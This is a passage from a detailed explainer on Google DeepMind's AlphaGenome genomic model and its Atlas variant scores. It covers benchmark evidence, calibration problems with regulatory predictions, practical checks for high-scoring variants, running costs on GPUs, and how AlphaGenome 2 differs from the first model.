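The last row resembles the situation of a patient with one causal variant among 10,000 rare ones. A good AUPRC on ClinVar therefore doesn't mean that most of a patient's high-scoring variants are harmful. The GREGoR test on solved cases is a better guide to whether they are.

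Comparisons within a row are fair if they include the strongest competing models, but the comparison for intronic variants may not. In the earlier ClinVar test by Avsec and colleagues, which included variants deep inside introns, Pangolin scored 0.64, nearly matching AlphaGenome. The two tests used different variants, but a model that scored so well in the first would be unlikely to score below 0.44 in the second. The new comparison therefore probably covered only general-purpose scores, and AVI's lead over a specialized splicing model like Pangolin would be much smaller.

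The 5′ result may arise because a variant there can create a false start signal ahead of the real one, so that the cell makes less protein from the same amount of RNA. AlphaGenome doesn't predict protein production, so it could miss this effect entirely. A low AVI score for a 5′ variant is therefore weak evidence that the variant is harmless.

Testing pathogenic against benign variants in ClinVar also leaves out most of the variants that people need help with. Most ClinVar entries are labeled "uncertain significance," according to Goodfire, an AI company that works on variant interpretation, and these are probably harder to rank than the variants geneticists have already classified.

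### Does AVI share evidence with ClinVar?

AVI and ClinVar can agree even if AlphaGenome's molecular prediction is wrong, because both depend on frequency data from gnomAD. Geneticists who submit classifications to ClinVar usually classify a variant as benign if it is common in gnomAD, and Cheng and colleagues trained AVI to give low scores to variants that resemble the common ones. Conservation can also make AVI and ClinVar agree, since it is one of AVI's inputs and geneticists often consult scores that include it.

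Switzerland Omics raises this objection and notes that removing variants that appear in both the training and test data doesn't fully solve it, because the classifications of the remaining variants still depend on the same kinds of evidence.

There are two reasons to think the problem is limited. AVI wasn't trained on ClinVar's labels, so it couldn't simply learn the habits of the geneticists who wrote them. The other tools in the table also depend on evolutionary evidence, so shared conservation data should help them too. Shared frequency data is the bigger concern, because it may favor AVI over the other tools. A stricter test would compare pathogenic variants only with benign ones that are equally rare.

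In the FuncVEP study of missense variants, as summarized by Geno'X, existing predictors were 11.3 points more accurate on clinical benchmarks than on functional ones. The gap was 7.8 points for the FuncVEP predictors, which learned from laboratory measurements. So shared evidence probably accounts for part of the existing predictors' gap, but clinical benchmarks also seem to be easier.

### Screens that edit the genome

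Laboratory measurements avoid most of this problem because they don't depend on anyone's classification. The most relevant ones for AVI come from saturation genome editing, which tests nearly every possible SNV in a stretch of a cell's own DNA.

1. Researchers choose a gene that the cells need to survive, at least under the conditions of the experiment.
2. They edit the DNA of millions of cells so that each cell carries one variant.
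3. They let the cells grow, usually for a week or more.
4. They sequence the DNA at the beginning and the end to see which variants have become rarer.

If the share of cells with a variant falls from 0.08% to 0.01%, the variant's score is log₂(0.01/0.08), or −3, which suggests that it damages the gene. A harmless variant's score stays close to zero.

Even a large experiment that aims to test every SNV in one gene can miss some. *Functional assessment of all ATM SNVs using prime editing and deep learning* reports measurements for 23,092 (84%) of the 27,513 possible SNVs, by the researchers' count, in *ATM*, a gene that helps cells repair DNA. The researchers grew edited cells with olaparib, a cancer drug that cells without working ATM tolerate poorly, then trained a model on the results to predict the effects of the other 4,421 SNVs.

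In the Atlas preprint, Cheng and colleagues compared AVI and other scores with ten "held-out" screens, meaning ones they hadn't used to develop AVI. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. According to Switzerland Omics, AVI had the highest correlation in eight of the ten screens.

That is unlikely to be luck. If AVI had one equally good rival, it would win eight or more of ten screens about 5% of the time, and with more such rivals the chance would be smaller. But a count of wins doesn't show how accurate AVI is. A correlation of 0.61 against a rival's 0.60 would count as one win, and so would 0.80 against 0.40.

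#### What the screens leave out

Most genome-editing screens cover exons and the edges of adjacent introns. Many harmful variants in these regions change the protein or damage a standard splice site. AVI can detect the protein changes through AlphaMissense and its protein-disruption flags, so it could do well in such a screen even if AlphaGenome contributed little.

The screens also measure only whether cells survive and grow. They miss a variant that disturbs a gene in the retina if the cell line doesn't use that gene, and they may miss one that slightly lowers a gene's expression if the cells can manage with less. Gayoso and colleagues add that editing works only at a limited number of places in the genome and in cell types that laboratories can easily handle.

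The ten screens are therefore good evidence against the circularity objection for coding DNA and nearby splice sites. The *DNM1* screen extends this evidence to a false splice site inside an intron, although SpliceAI and Pangolin did almost as well there. None of these screens shows whether AlphaGenome's predictions for enhancers are right.

### An independent test on 15 regulatory elements

The July 2026 preprint *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* examines promoters and enhancers to find out whether a raw AlphaGenome score means the same thing everywhere in the genome. If it doesn't, using one cutoff for all variants makes little sense. The preprint's author has no affiliation with Google DeepMind.

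The measurements came from an earlier study led by Martin Kircher, one of the creators of CADD. His team made nearly every possible SNV in a set of regulatory elements and tested the variants with reporter assays. In a reporter assay, researchers copy an element into a separate piece of DNA, next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure. If changing a letter in the element lowers that gene's activity, the letter probably matters.

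The author of the July preprint scored 20,549 variants in 15 of these elements with AlphaGenome and compared how widely the predicted and measured effects were spread. A ratio of 1 means that the two spreads match. The table shows nine of the elements:

| Target gene | Distance from the gene's start (letters) | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
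| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *PKLR* | 191 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| *FOXE1* | 328 | 1.80 | −0.02 |
| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *ZFAND3* | 11,939 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Predicted effects tend to be too large close to a gene and too small far from it. Across all 15 elements, the correlation between distance from the gene and the ratio of predicted to measured effect is −0.80. No single correction factor could fix this, because some scores would have to shrink and others grow.

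#### What the test means for stored scores

An RNA-seq score of 0.1 means a predicted rise in expression of about 11%. In the *TERT* promoter, the typical spread of AlphaGenome's scores is 0.300, so 0.1 is unremarkable. In the *SORT1* enhancer, the typical spread is 0.008, so the same score is about 12 times as large as the spread. A cutoff of 0.2 would exclude the *SORT1* variant, even though AlphaGenome ranks it far above neighboring variants.

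*Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals*, a study of mutations that arise during life, used such a cutoff. It counted a mutation as functional if AlphaGenome predicted that it would change the expression of any gene within a million letters by more than 0.2 on a log₂ scale, or about 15%. A mutation could also qualify through any of three more specialized tools. If the July results hold generally, the AlphaGenome cutoff will count too many mutations in promoters as functional and miss many functional ones in distant enhancers.

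The stored Atlas scores come from the same model, so they should have the same problem. Quantile scores don't remove it if they compare an enhancer variant with common variants at all distances. The July preprint predates AVI, so it doesn't test it. AVI's conservation inputs may make up for some of the lost signal, but its RNA-seq input probably has the same bias.

Comparing a variant with its neighbors, as in the region scan described earlier, helps in judging a prediction. In the preprint, the spread of AlphaGenome's RNA-seq scores shrinks about 25-fold between promoters and positions 100,000 letters away, while the spread of its chromatin accessibility scores shrinks only about twofold. This suggests that for a variant in a distant enhancer, the predicted change in accessibility is a better first clue than the predicted change in the gene's expression.

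The colorectal cancer variant rs6983267, for example, is probably inside the *MYC* element in the test, because both lie about 335,000 letters from *MYC*. AlphaGenome's scores in that element had a correlation of only 0.13 with the measured effects, so a small stored *MYC* expression score for this variant is very weak evidence that it has little effect on *MYC*.

#### How strong the evidence is

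Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment. A reporter assay places every element right next to the reporter gene, however far the element normally is from its own gene. An enhancer 123,000 letters from its gene may have less influence in the genome than in the assay, particularly if other enhancers also act on the gene. It could therefore be correct for predicted effects to shrink somewhat with distance. The preprint acknowledges that reporter activity may differ from the effect on the real gene, but still uses the assay as the standard.

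The shrinkage can't all be an artifact, because Avsec and colleagues also found that the model underestimates the effects of distant enhancers. It is unclear how much of the shrinkage is error.

In the July preprint, the median correlation within an element was about 0.4 for the eight promoters and only 0.13 for the seven elements farther away, so its conclusion that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within an element seems too generous. With all the variants pooled, AlphaGenome scored 0.56 at identifying the functional ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Adjusting the scores for each element raised this only to 0.59, and the improvement could easily be due to chance. The adjustment should have helped more if differences in scale between elements were the main problem, so much of the weakness seems to be in the ranking itself.

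The test may also have made AlphaGenome look worse than it is. For each variant, the author took the largest effect across some 400 tracks rather than the effect in the track closest to the cells in the experiment, so an irrelevant tissue could determine the score.

Predictions that correlate only moderately with measurements can still help a laboratory choose which variants to test, as the *TERT* promoter shows. C228T, the most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer, had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in glioblastoma cells. AlphaGenome correctly predicted a gain in activity but ranked the variant 14th. A laboratory that tested the 20 top-ranked variants would therefore include C228T, although the preprint presents this result as a failure.

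### Other tests since January 2026

Particle.news reports that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics center, tested AlphaGenome against roughly 500,000 new experiments. The outlet says the outside evidence supports research use but not clinical use.

In DeepMind's work on AlphaGenome 2, Gayoso and colleagues tested models on variants that probably change gene expression in particular cell types, as measured in single cells. At 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 recovered twice as many of these variants as earlier models, including a version of the first AlphaGenome that they had retrained for the task. The earlier models must therefore have missed at least half of the variants, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a variant because the Atlas shows no effect in one particular cell type.

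Kristian Helin, who heads the Institute of Cancer Research in London, identified the same weakness in January. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*, he praised the model's predictions of splicing and overall gene expression but called regulation specific to cell types "an important challenge." Another comment there attributes the weakness to training data that are too small and poorly standardized.

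### Known weak spots

Žiga Avsec acknowledged at the launch that enhancers are a weak spot, according to SiliconANGLE. Smithsonian Magazine reports that DeepMind has described distance as a problem mainly for variants more than 100,000 letters from the gene they regulate. The July results suggest caution at much shorter distances. The *ZFAND3* element is about 12,000 letters from its gene, and the predicted effects there had a tenth of the spread of the measured ones.

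AlphaGenome's predictions leave out indirect effects. Many genes make transcription factors, which control other genes across the genome. When the insertion near *TAL1* makes that gene more active, for example, the extra TAL1 protein can change the activity of genes on other chromosomes. AlphaGenome compares predictions only within a window of a million DNA letters, so it can predict the rise in *TAL1* activity but not the protein's effects on genes elsewhere. A researcher who finds a strong effect on a transcription factor's gene has to look up that factor's targets separately.

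Because the Atlas scores each variant alone, it also can't predict how gene activity differs between two people. In a Chinese news report, Avsec says that researchers can try to account for combinations of variants with statistical methods (文, 2026, *DeepMind全新基因组“图谱”绘制90亿个人类基因突变的影响*).

Some errors come from the software or the model's design. Users have noticed that predicted RNA-seq effects tend to be larger for variants to the left of a gene than for those to its right, which has no obvious biological explanation. Google DeepMind updated the quantile scores in June 2026 and fixed a problem with indel scoring in July. The July preprint reports that neither change affected the raw scores of SNVs. Researchers comparing Atlas results with older API results should still recompute quantile or indel scores from before those dates.

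#### Why AlphaFold is a misleading comparison

Avsec says the Atlas is not as accurate as the AlphaFold Database, though Google DeepMind's comparison of the two could lead biologists to expect similar accuracy. Peter Koo, a computational biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called AlphaGenome "an engineering marvel" in The New York Times (2026), but he and other outside experts cautioned that much work remains.

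Weak predictions are harder to spot in AlphaGenome Atlas than in the AlphaFold database, which gives each part of a protein structure a confidence score so that biologists can see which parts to ignore. AlphaGenome's scores show the size of a predicted effect, and a prediction of a large effect can still be wrong. Users have to infer reliability from the class of variant, its distance from the gene and the cell type.

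Opinions differ on how much this limits the Atlas. Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute, whose research uses genome-editing screens, told Live Science that it "looks like a great resource" (*Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*). The article describes Findlay as uninvolved, although Google DeepMind's announcement thanks Findlay, among others, for support and feedback. Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute expects the Atlas to be very useful but not revolutionary, 文 reports. Lehner considers the accuracy of such models far from excellent and wants more effort put into producing experimental data.

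These views are compatible because a database that often ranks the right variant near the top can save a laboratory months of work, even if it is wrong too often for anyone to rely on a single prediction.

### Why doctors may not rely on it

Google DeepMind says that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use." The company also says that the Atlas is no substitute for professional medical advice, diagnosis or treatment.

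For clinical use, a score must be calibrated to show how much it changes the probability that a variant is harmful. Suppose that 40% of known harmful variants and 2% of harmless ones had an AVI score of at least 25. Such a score would be 20 times as common among harmful variants, a likelihood ratio of 20. If a variant had a one in 1,000 chance of being the cause, a score in this range would raise the probability to about 2%. If the gene and the inheritance pattern already made the chance one in ten, the same score would raise it to about 69%.

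Researchers have calibrated several missense predictors in this way and matched their scores to the levels of evidence in the clinical guidelines. AlphaGenome has no such calibration, according to the July preprint.

Lehner says nobody should yet make clinical decisions based on such models alone. Kircher also warns against using the Atlas in place of experiments, but calls it a practical and generous way to let more people use a powerful model.

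### Checking one high-scoring variant

These checks go from the quickest to the most expensive. The *DNM1* variant, which has an AVI score of 25, serves as the example.

1. **Confirm the position and the letters.** Check the reference letter against hg38. The *TERT* variant C228T takes its name from position 1,295,228 in hg19, but in hg38 it is at 1,295,113. The two are only 115 letters apart, so a score for the wrong position could look quite plausible.
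2. **Find out what drives the score.** For the *DNM1* variant, splicing accounts for 69%, and splicing is one of AlphaGenome's strengths. If the score depends on an enhancer, the evidence is weaker, and the distance to the gene matters.
3. **Compare the variant with its neighbors.** Scan a few hundred letters around it to see whether it stands out or belongs to a small cluster over a known motif.
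4. **Look at the right cells.** Choose tracks from a tissue that uses the gene, such as the brain for *DNM1*, and check the active-allele score to make sure that there is a signal to change. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, a study of a blood-group gene, used only predictions for K562 cells because those cells express the gene.
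5. **Try a different kind of predictor.** For splicing, use Pangolin or SpliceAI. Pangolin also predicts a new splice site for the *DNM1* variant. Agreement is reassuring, but less so than it appears, because the tools learned from similar data and can make the same mistakes.
6. **Search for existing measurements.** Look for a genome-editing screen, a reporter assay or RNA data from people who carry the variant. If ClinVar has an entry, read the evidence behind it, since a classification that rests on computer predictions adds almost nothing new.
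7. **Measure the predicted effect.** For a splicing variant, sequence the RNA from cells that use the affected exon. For an enhancer variant, edit the letter in a suitable cell type and measure the target gene. Write down the expected direction and rough size of the change beforehand, so that an unexpected result can't pass for a confirmation.

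## When a stored prediction is not enough

Each prediction in the Atlas is for a single change to one reference sequence. Some variants have no score, and for others the stored score can mislead because the person's DNA differs from the reference in more than one place. In those cases, a researcher has to run AlphaGenome or its successor on the person's or tumor's own sequence.

### What a table of single changes can't answer

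#### Two variants on the same chromosome copy

A haplotype is the set of variants on one copy of a chromosome. The stored scores of two variants on a haplotype give their combined effect only if neither variant changes the other's effect.

Suppose a stretch of reference DNA has an openness signal of 100. The table shows three ways in which variants A and B could combine, with log₂ scores in brackets:

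| What the variants do | A alone | B alone | Sum of the two scores | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act independently | 50 (−1.0) | 50 (−1.0) | −2.0 | 25 (−2.0) |
| Break the same binding site | 50 (−1.0) | 50 (−1.0) | −2.0 | 50 (−1.0) |
| Break two sites, either of which can keep the DNA open | 90 (−0.15) | 90 (−0.15) | −0.3 | 20 (−2.3) |

The last row is the most worrying for someone searching for the cause of a disease. Both variants have low stored scores, so a filter would probably discard them, even though together they remove 80% of the signal.

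An AVI score can also overstate a variant's effect when the same codon contains a second variant. The codon CAG stands for the amino acid glutamine. Changing the C to a T gives TAG, a stop signal, so this variant is likely to have a high AVI score. But if the same copy of the gene also has a T in place of the G, the codon is TAT, which stands for tyrosine, and the protein continues with only one amino acid changed.

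Google DeepMind's *Haplotype analysis*, a sample program, tests a real pair of mutations near the start of *TERT*, a gene that lets cancer cells keep dividing. One is C228T, the mutation from the previous section, and the other is 22 letters away. The program enters both as a single replacement of 23 letters:

```python
both = genome.Variant(
    chromosome="chr5",
    position=1295113,
    reference_bases="GGGGGCTGGGCCGGGGACCCGGG",
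    alternate_bases="AGGGGCTGGGCCGGGGACCCGGA",
)
```

Only the first and last letters change. Each mutation alone creates a binding site for GABPA, a transcription factor of the ETS family. AlphaGenome predicts a larger effect for the pair than for either one. Google DeepMind suggests that GABPA proteins at the two sites might help each other bind, or that the pair might open a wider stretch of DNA. One mutation is usually enough for the cancer, so tumors almost never have both, which makes the prediction hard to check against patients.

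Before combining two variants, a researcher has to know that they are on the same copy of the chromosome. Standard sequencing reads DNA in pieces of a few hundred letters at most, so it can show this directly only for variants that are close together. For variants farther apart, the researcher can use the parents' DNA or a long-read method. Ten variants near a gene could form 1,024 combinations, but a person has only two copies, so once the researcher knows which variants are on each, the model needs to be run only on those two sequences and the reference.

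Google DeepMind says, however, that it has neither designed nor validated AlphaGenome for predictions on whole personal genomes, which it calls a known challenge for AI models. Running variants together is more useful for answering a specific question, such as whether two neighboring variants interfere with each other, than for estimating a person's overall gene activity.

#### New indels, rearrangements and missing sequence

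Predicting the effect of an indel that nobody had recorded when DeepMind built the Atlas requires running the model, but this no longer takes programming. JBrowse's *AlphaGenome predictions* describes a plugin for JBrowse, a free genome browser, that lets users query the model from a menu. In the example, the plugin scores a cancer-causing insertion near *TAL1* and displays the enhancer that the insertion is predicted to create. The plugin is still in beta.

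Large rearrangements take more preparation. A researcher can build the altered DNA by hand and run it through AlphaGenome's `predict_sequence` function, which accepts any sequence of a supported length. To study the loss of 50,000 letters, for example, they would join the DNA on either side of the deletion and add another 50,000 letters at the edges to bring the sequence back to a supported length. Positions beyond the deletion then no longer line up with the reference, so comparing the total signal over each gene is safer than comparing the tracks letter by letter.

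The same function works for DNA that hg38 lacks, such as a long insertion found only in some populations. But Google DeepMind has not benchmarked the models on large structural variants, artificial sequences or windows with many unknown letters. The model still returns normal-looking predictions for these, so laboratory confirmation matters more than it does for an SNV.

#### Cell types without a track

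If the Atlas lacks a cell type, running the first AlphaGenome won't help, because a live run predicts the same tracks that DeepMind used for the Atlas. A lab with its own measurements can fine-tune the model by training it further on them. Otherwise, it can use AlphaGenome 2, which accepts a description of the cell.

### Three ways to run the first model

The hosted API is the easiest choice for non-commercial work on up to a few thousand variants. It needs no special hardware, but Google DeepMind warns that its speed varies with demand, and a lab has to send its variants to an outside server.

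Downloading the model avoids both problems. Users log in to the website Hugging Face, accept the non-commercial terms and get access immediately. The lab then pays for the GPU and for someone to maintain the software. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* also allows users to modify the model, but a fine-tuned version carries the same non-commercial restrictions.

Downloading the model also helps academic groups that build their own predictors. The API's terms forbid training on its results, but Google DeepMind says that a new model trained on the downloaded model's predictions must come under the same terms as AlphaGenome. A university lab could therefore train a non-commercial predictor on scores it computes with the downloaded model, though not on the stored Atlas scores.

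Companies can deploy the model on Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud, an administrator first has to make sure the project has a quota for H100 or A100 chips in the chosen region. The cost depends mainly on how long the chips run.

### How long 10,000 variants take

In April 2026, researchers timed AlphaGenome on seven types of Nvidia GPU at the University of Washington and Stanford. For each type, they discarded three warm-up runs and took the median time of the next ten. Except in the last row, the table gives their results for DeepMind's own code and a full window of 1,048,576 letters. The final column shows the time for 10,000 variants, which takes 20,000 runs because each variant needs one run for the reference sequence and one for the altered sequence.

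| GPU | Memory on the card (GB) | Peak memory used (GB) | Time per run (seconds) | Time for 10,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 | 34.6 | 0.20 | 1.1 hours |
| H100 | 80 | 34.6 | 0.22 | 1.2 hours |
| A100 | 80 | 36.1 | 0.68 | 3.8 hours |
| L40S | 48 | 35.8 | 0.87 | 4.8 hours |
| L40 | 48 | 35.8 | 1.04 | 5.8 hours |
| A40 | 48 | 35.8 | 1.33 | 7.4 hours |
| RTX 6000 (half-length window) | 24 | 12.5 | 4.74 | 26 hours |

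A lab doesn't need the newest hardware, because an A40 can finish the job overnight. If a rented H100 costs $5 an hour, scoring 10,000 variants costs about $6.

Memory is the stricter limit. A full window needs about 35 GB, so it doesn't fit on a 24 GB card. The RTX 6000 in the test is an older model that doesn't support the number format DeepMind's code uses. The researchers instead ran a community version written in a different framework, PyTorch, which partly explains why the card was slow.

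These times cover only the model's calculations. Fetching sequences, applying the variant scorers and saving results take extra time, but sharing reference runs between neighboring variants can cut the total by almost half.

A shorter window saves much more time. With 131,072 letters, the H100 would finish in 10 minutes and the A40 in 53. The shorter window may be acceptable for studying splicing, but not for distant enhancers.

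The least demanding form of fine-tuning trains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal signals into a new track. With a full window, this took 14 to 27 GB of memory in the tests. Retraining all 450 million of the model's parameters took 76 to 89 GB, which only the H200 could handle comfortably. On the H100, full retraining worked with DeepMind's code but ran out of memory with the PyTorch version.

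### How AlphaGenome 2 differs

The first AlphaGenome predicts all its tracks together from the DNA alone. AlphaGenome 2 also takes a condition as input (a tissue, cell type or cell state) and predicts the tracks for that condition only.

The condition is a list of 256 numbers. At each stage of the network, the model uses the list to calculate a scale and an offset for every internal signal:

new signal = scale × old signal + offset

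Suppose one signal responds to a motif that matters in T cells but not in neurons, and its value is 2.0. For a T cell, the scale might be 0.9 and the offset 0.1, giving 2.0 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. For a neuron, the scale might be 0.1 and the offset 0, giving 0.2. The motif would then have little effect on the later stages for neurons.

Gayoso and colleagues tested how early in the network the condition has to enter. Adding it only in the last part barely improved on a model with no condition. Most of the improvement came from adding it in the earlier stages. This suggests that the first AlphaGenome has trouble with similar cell types partly because its design uses the same internal signals for every tissue until the very end, and that more data alone might not have solved the problem.

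#### Using a lab's own cells

Researchers can choose a condition from a list or create one from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene expression in individual cells. To create one, they supply data from up to 256 human cells, which a separate network called the cell encoder converts into a condition. DeepMind trained the encoder on cells sampled from 107 million human profiles, while keeping the DNA model fixed. The profiles cover 68 tissues, according to *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

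A lab that studies immune cells after a vaccination, for example, can get predictions for those cells without fine-tuning. It needs expression data from the cells, but not from the hundreds of donors researchers would otherwise need to connect variants with expression. Google DeepMind cautions that the model may miss distinctive features of cells that are very different from those in the training data.

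#### What "double the recall" means

The doubled recall in the previous section comes from a test on TenK10K, a large study of gene expression in single immune cells. Such studies find expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), places in the genome where people with different DNA letters tend to have different levels of a gene's RNA. Gayoso and colleagues report that, at 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants and the fine-tuned first model found 16%.

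If there were 1,000 causal variants, AlphaGenome 2 would flag about 333 variants, 300 of them correctly. The older model would flag 178, 160 of them correctly. This is a big improvement, but AlphaGenome 2 would still miss 700 causal variants, so a low score from it doesn't rule out a variant as causal either. Immune cells are among the easiest human cells to collect and study, so the gain might be smaller in tissues with less training data.

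#### Measured and imputed tracks

AlphaGenome 2 can predict a kind of measurement that nobody has made in a given cell type. For instance, it might predict histone marks in a type of neuron for which only openness data exist. Each track has one of three labels:

- `observed`: the training data included this measurement for this condition.
- `imputed_supported`: they didn't, but the model can infer the track from another measurement in the same condition.
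- `imputed_exploratory`: DeepMind hasn't benchmarked this kind of inference and advises treating the result as a hypothesis.

The Atlas has no equivalent of the last two, because all its tracks correspond to real experiments. Anyone who moves from the Atlas to AlphaGenome 2 should check the label before comparing two cell types, because a difference between an observed track and an exploratory one could come from the imputation.

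#### Enhancer links and 7 million variants

DeepMind also used AlphaGenome 2 to predict which enhancers act on which genes across hundreds of human cell types. According to the preprint, AlphaGenome 2 does this better than the fine-tuned first model. These predictions can suggest a target gene for a variant in a distant enhancer, which is where the Atlas is weakest.

The accompanying scores are meant to show a variant's likely target gene, the direction of its effect and the cells involved. They cover nearly 7 million variants that are common or associated with a trait. The colorectal cancer variant rs6983267 meets those criteria, but the *DNM1* variant doesn't because nobody in gnomAD carries it, so a rare disease team would have to run the model to get these scores.

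### Choosing between the two models

| | First AlphaGenome | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tissues per prediction | All at once | One condition |
| New cell types | Fine-tuning | Up to 256 of the user's own cells |
| Outputs the other lacks | PRO-cap | DNA methylation |
| Scores | Raw and quantile | Raw only |
| Non-commercial access | API or download | API |
| Commercial access | Google Cloud | Private preview |

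If the relevant tissue is unknown, it makes sense to start with the first AlphaGenome model or the Atlas, then use AlphaGenome 2 for the few cell types that look promising. Scoring 10,000 variants in 100 conditions with AlphaGenome 2 takes a million predictions, the point at which Google DeepMind considers the API unsuitable.

AlphaGenome 2 is available through version 2.0.0 of the AlphaGenome package. DeepMind plans to release the model's code and weights once a journal publishes the paper. Until then, labs that must keep patient data on their own computers can use only the first model.

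### Recording the version

There is already a newer model than the one that produced the stored predictions. In its launch announcement, Google DeepMind calls the Atlas "a baseline rather than an endpoint" and says it expects the maps to improve as its models do. The company doesn't give a date for a new edition or commit to recomputing the Atlas.

A new edition could change a variant's AVI score even if the variant's own predictions stayed the same, because the PHRED scale is a ranking. If better enhancer predictions moved 5 million SNVs into the top 1%, 5 million others would fall out of it, to scores below 20, and a filter at 20 would drop them from a patient's list.

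Scores can also change when the code is updated, even if the model stays the same. In April 2026, Google DeepMind released version 0.2.0 of the code for the downloadable model. The update corrected which stretches of DNA count as part of a gene in splice-site scoring and added alignment of splice-junction predictions for indels. Two labs with the same weights could therefore report different splicing scores for the same variant if only one had updated the code.

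A methods note should name the model as well as the package version, because version 2.0.0 of the AlphaGenome package gives access to both models. It might read: "AVI scores from the AlphaGenome Atlas bulk file, downloaded October 14, 2026; live predictions from the first AlphaGenome (`alphagenome.models.v1`), package version 2.0.0, hg38, 1,048,576-letter window." For AlphaGenome 2, the note should also name the condition or identify the cells that defined it. Keeping the downloaded file, or at least its checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), lets another group confirm that it has the same scores.
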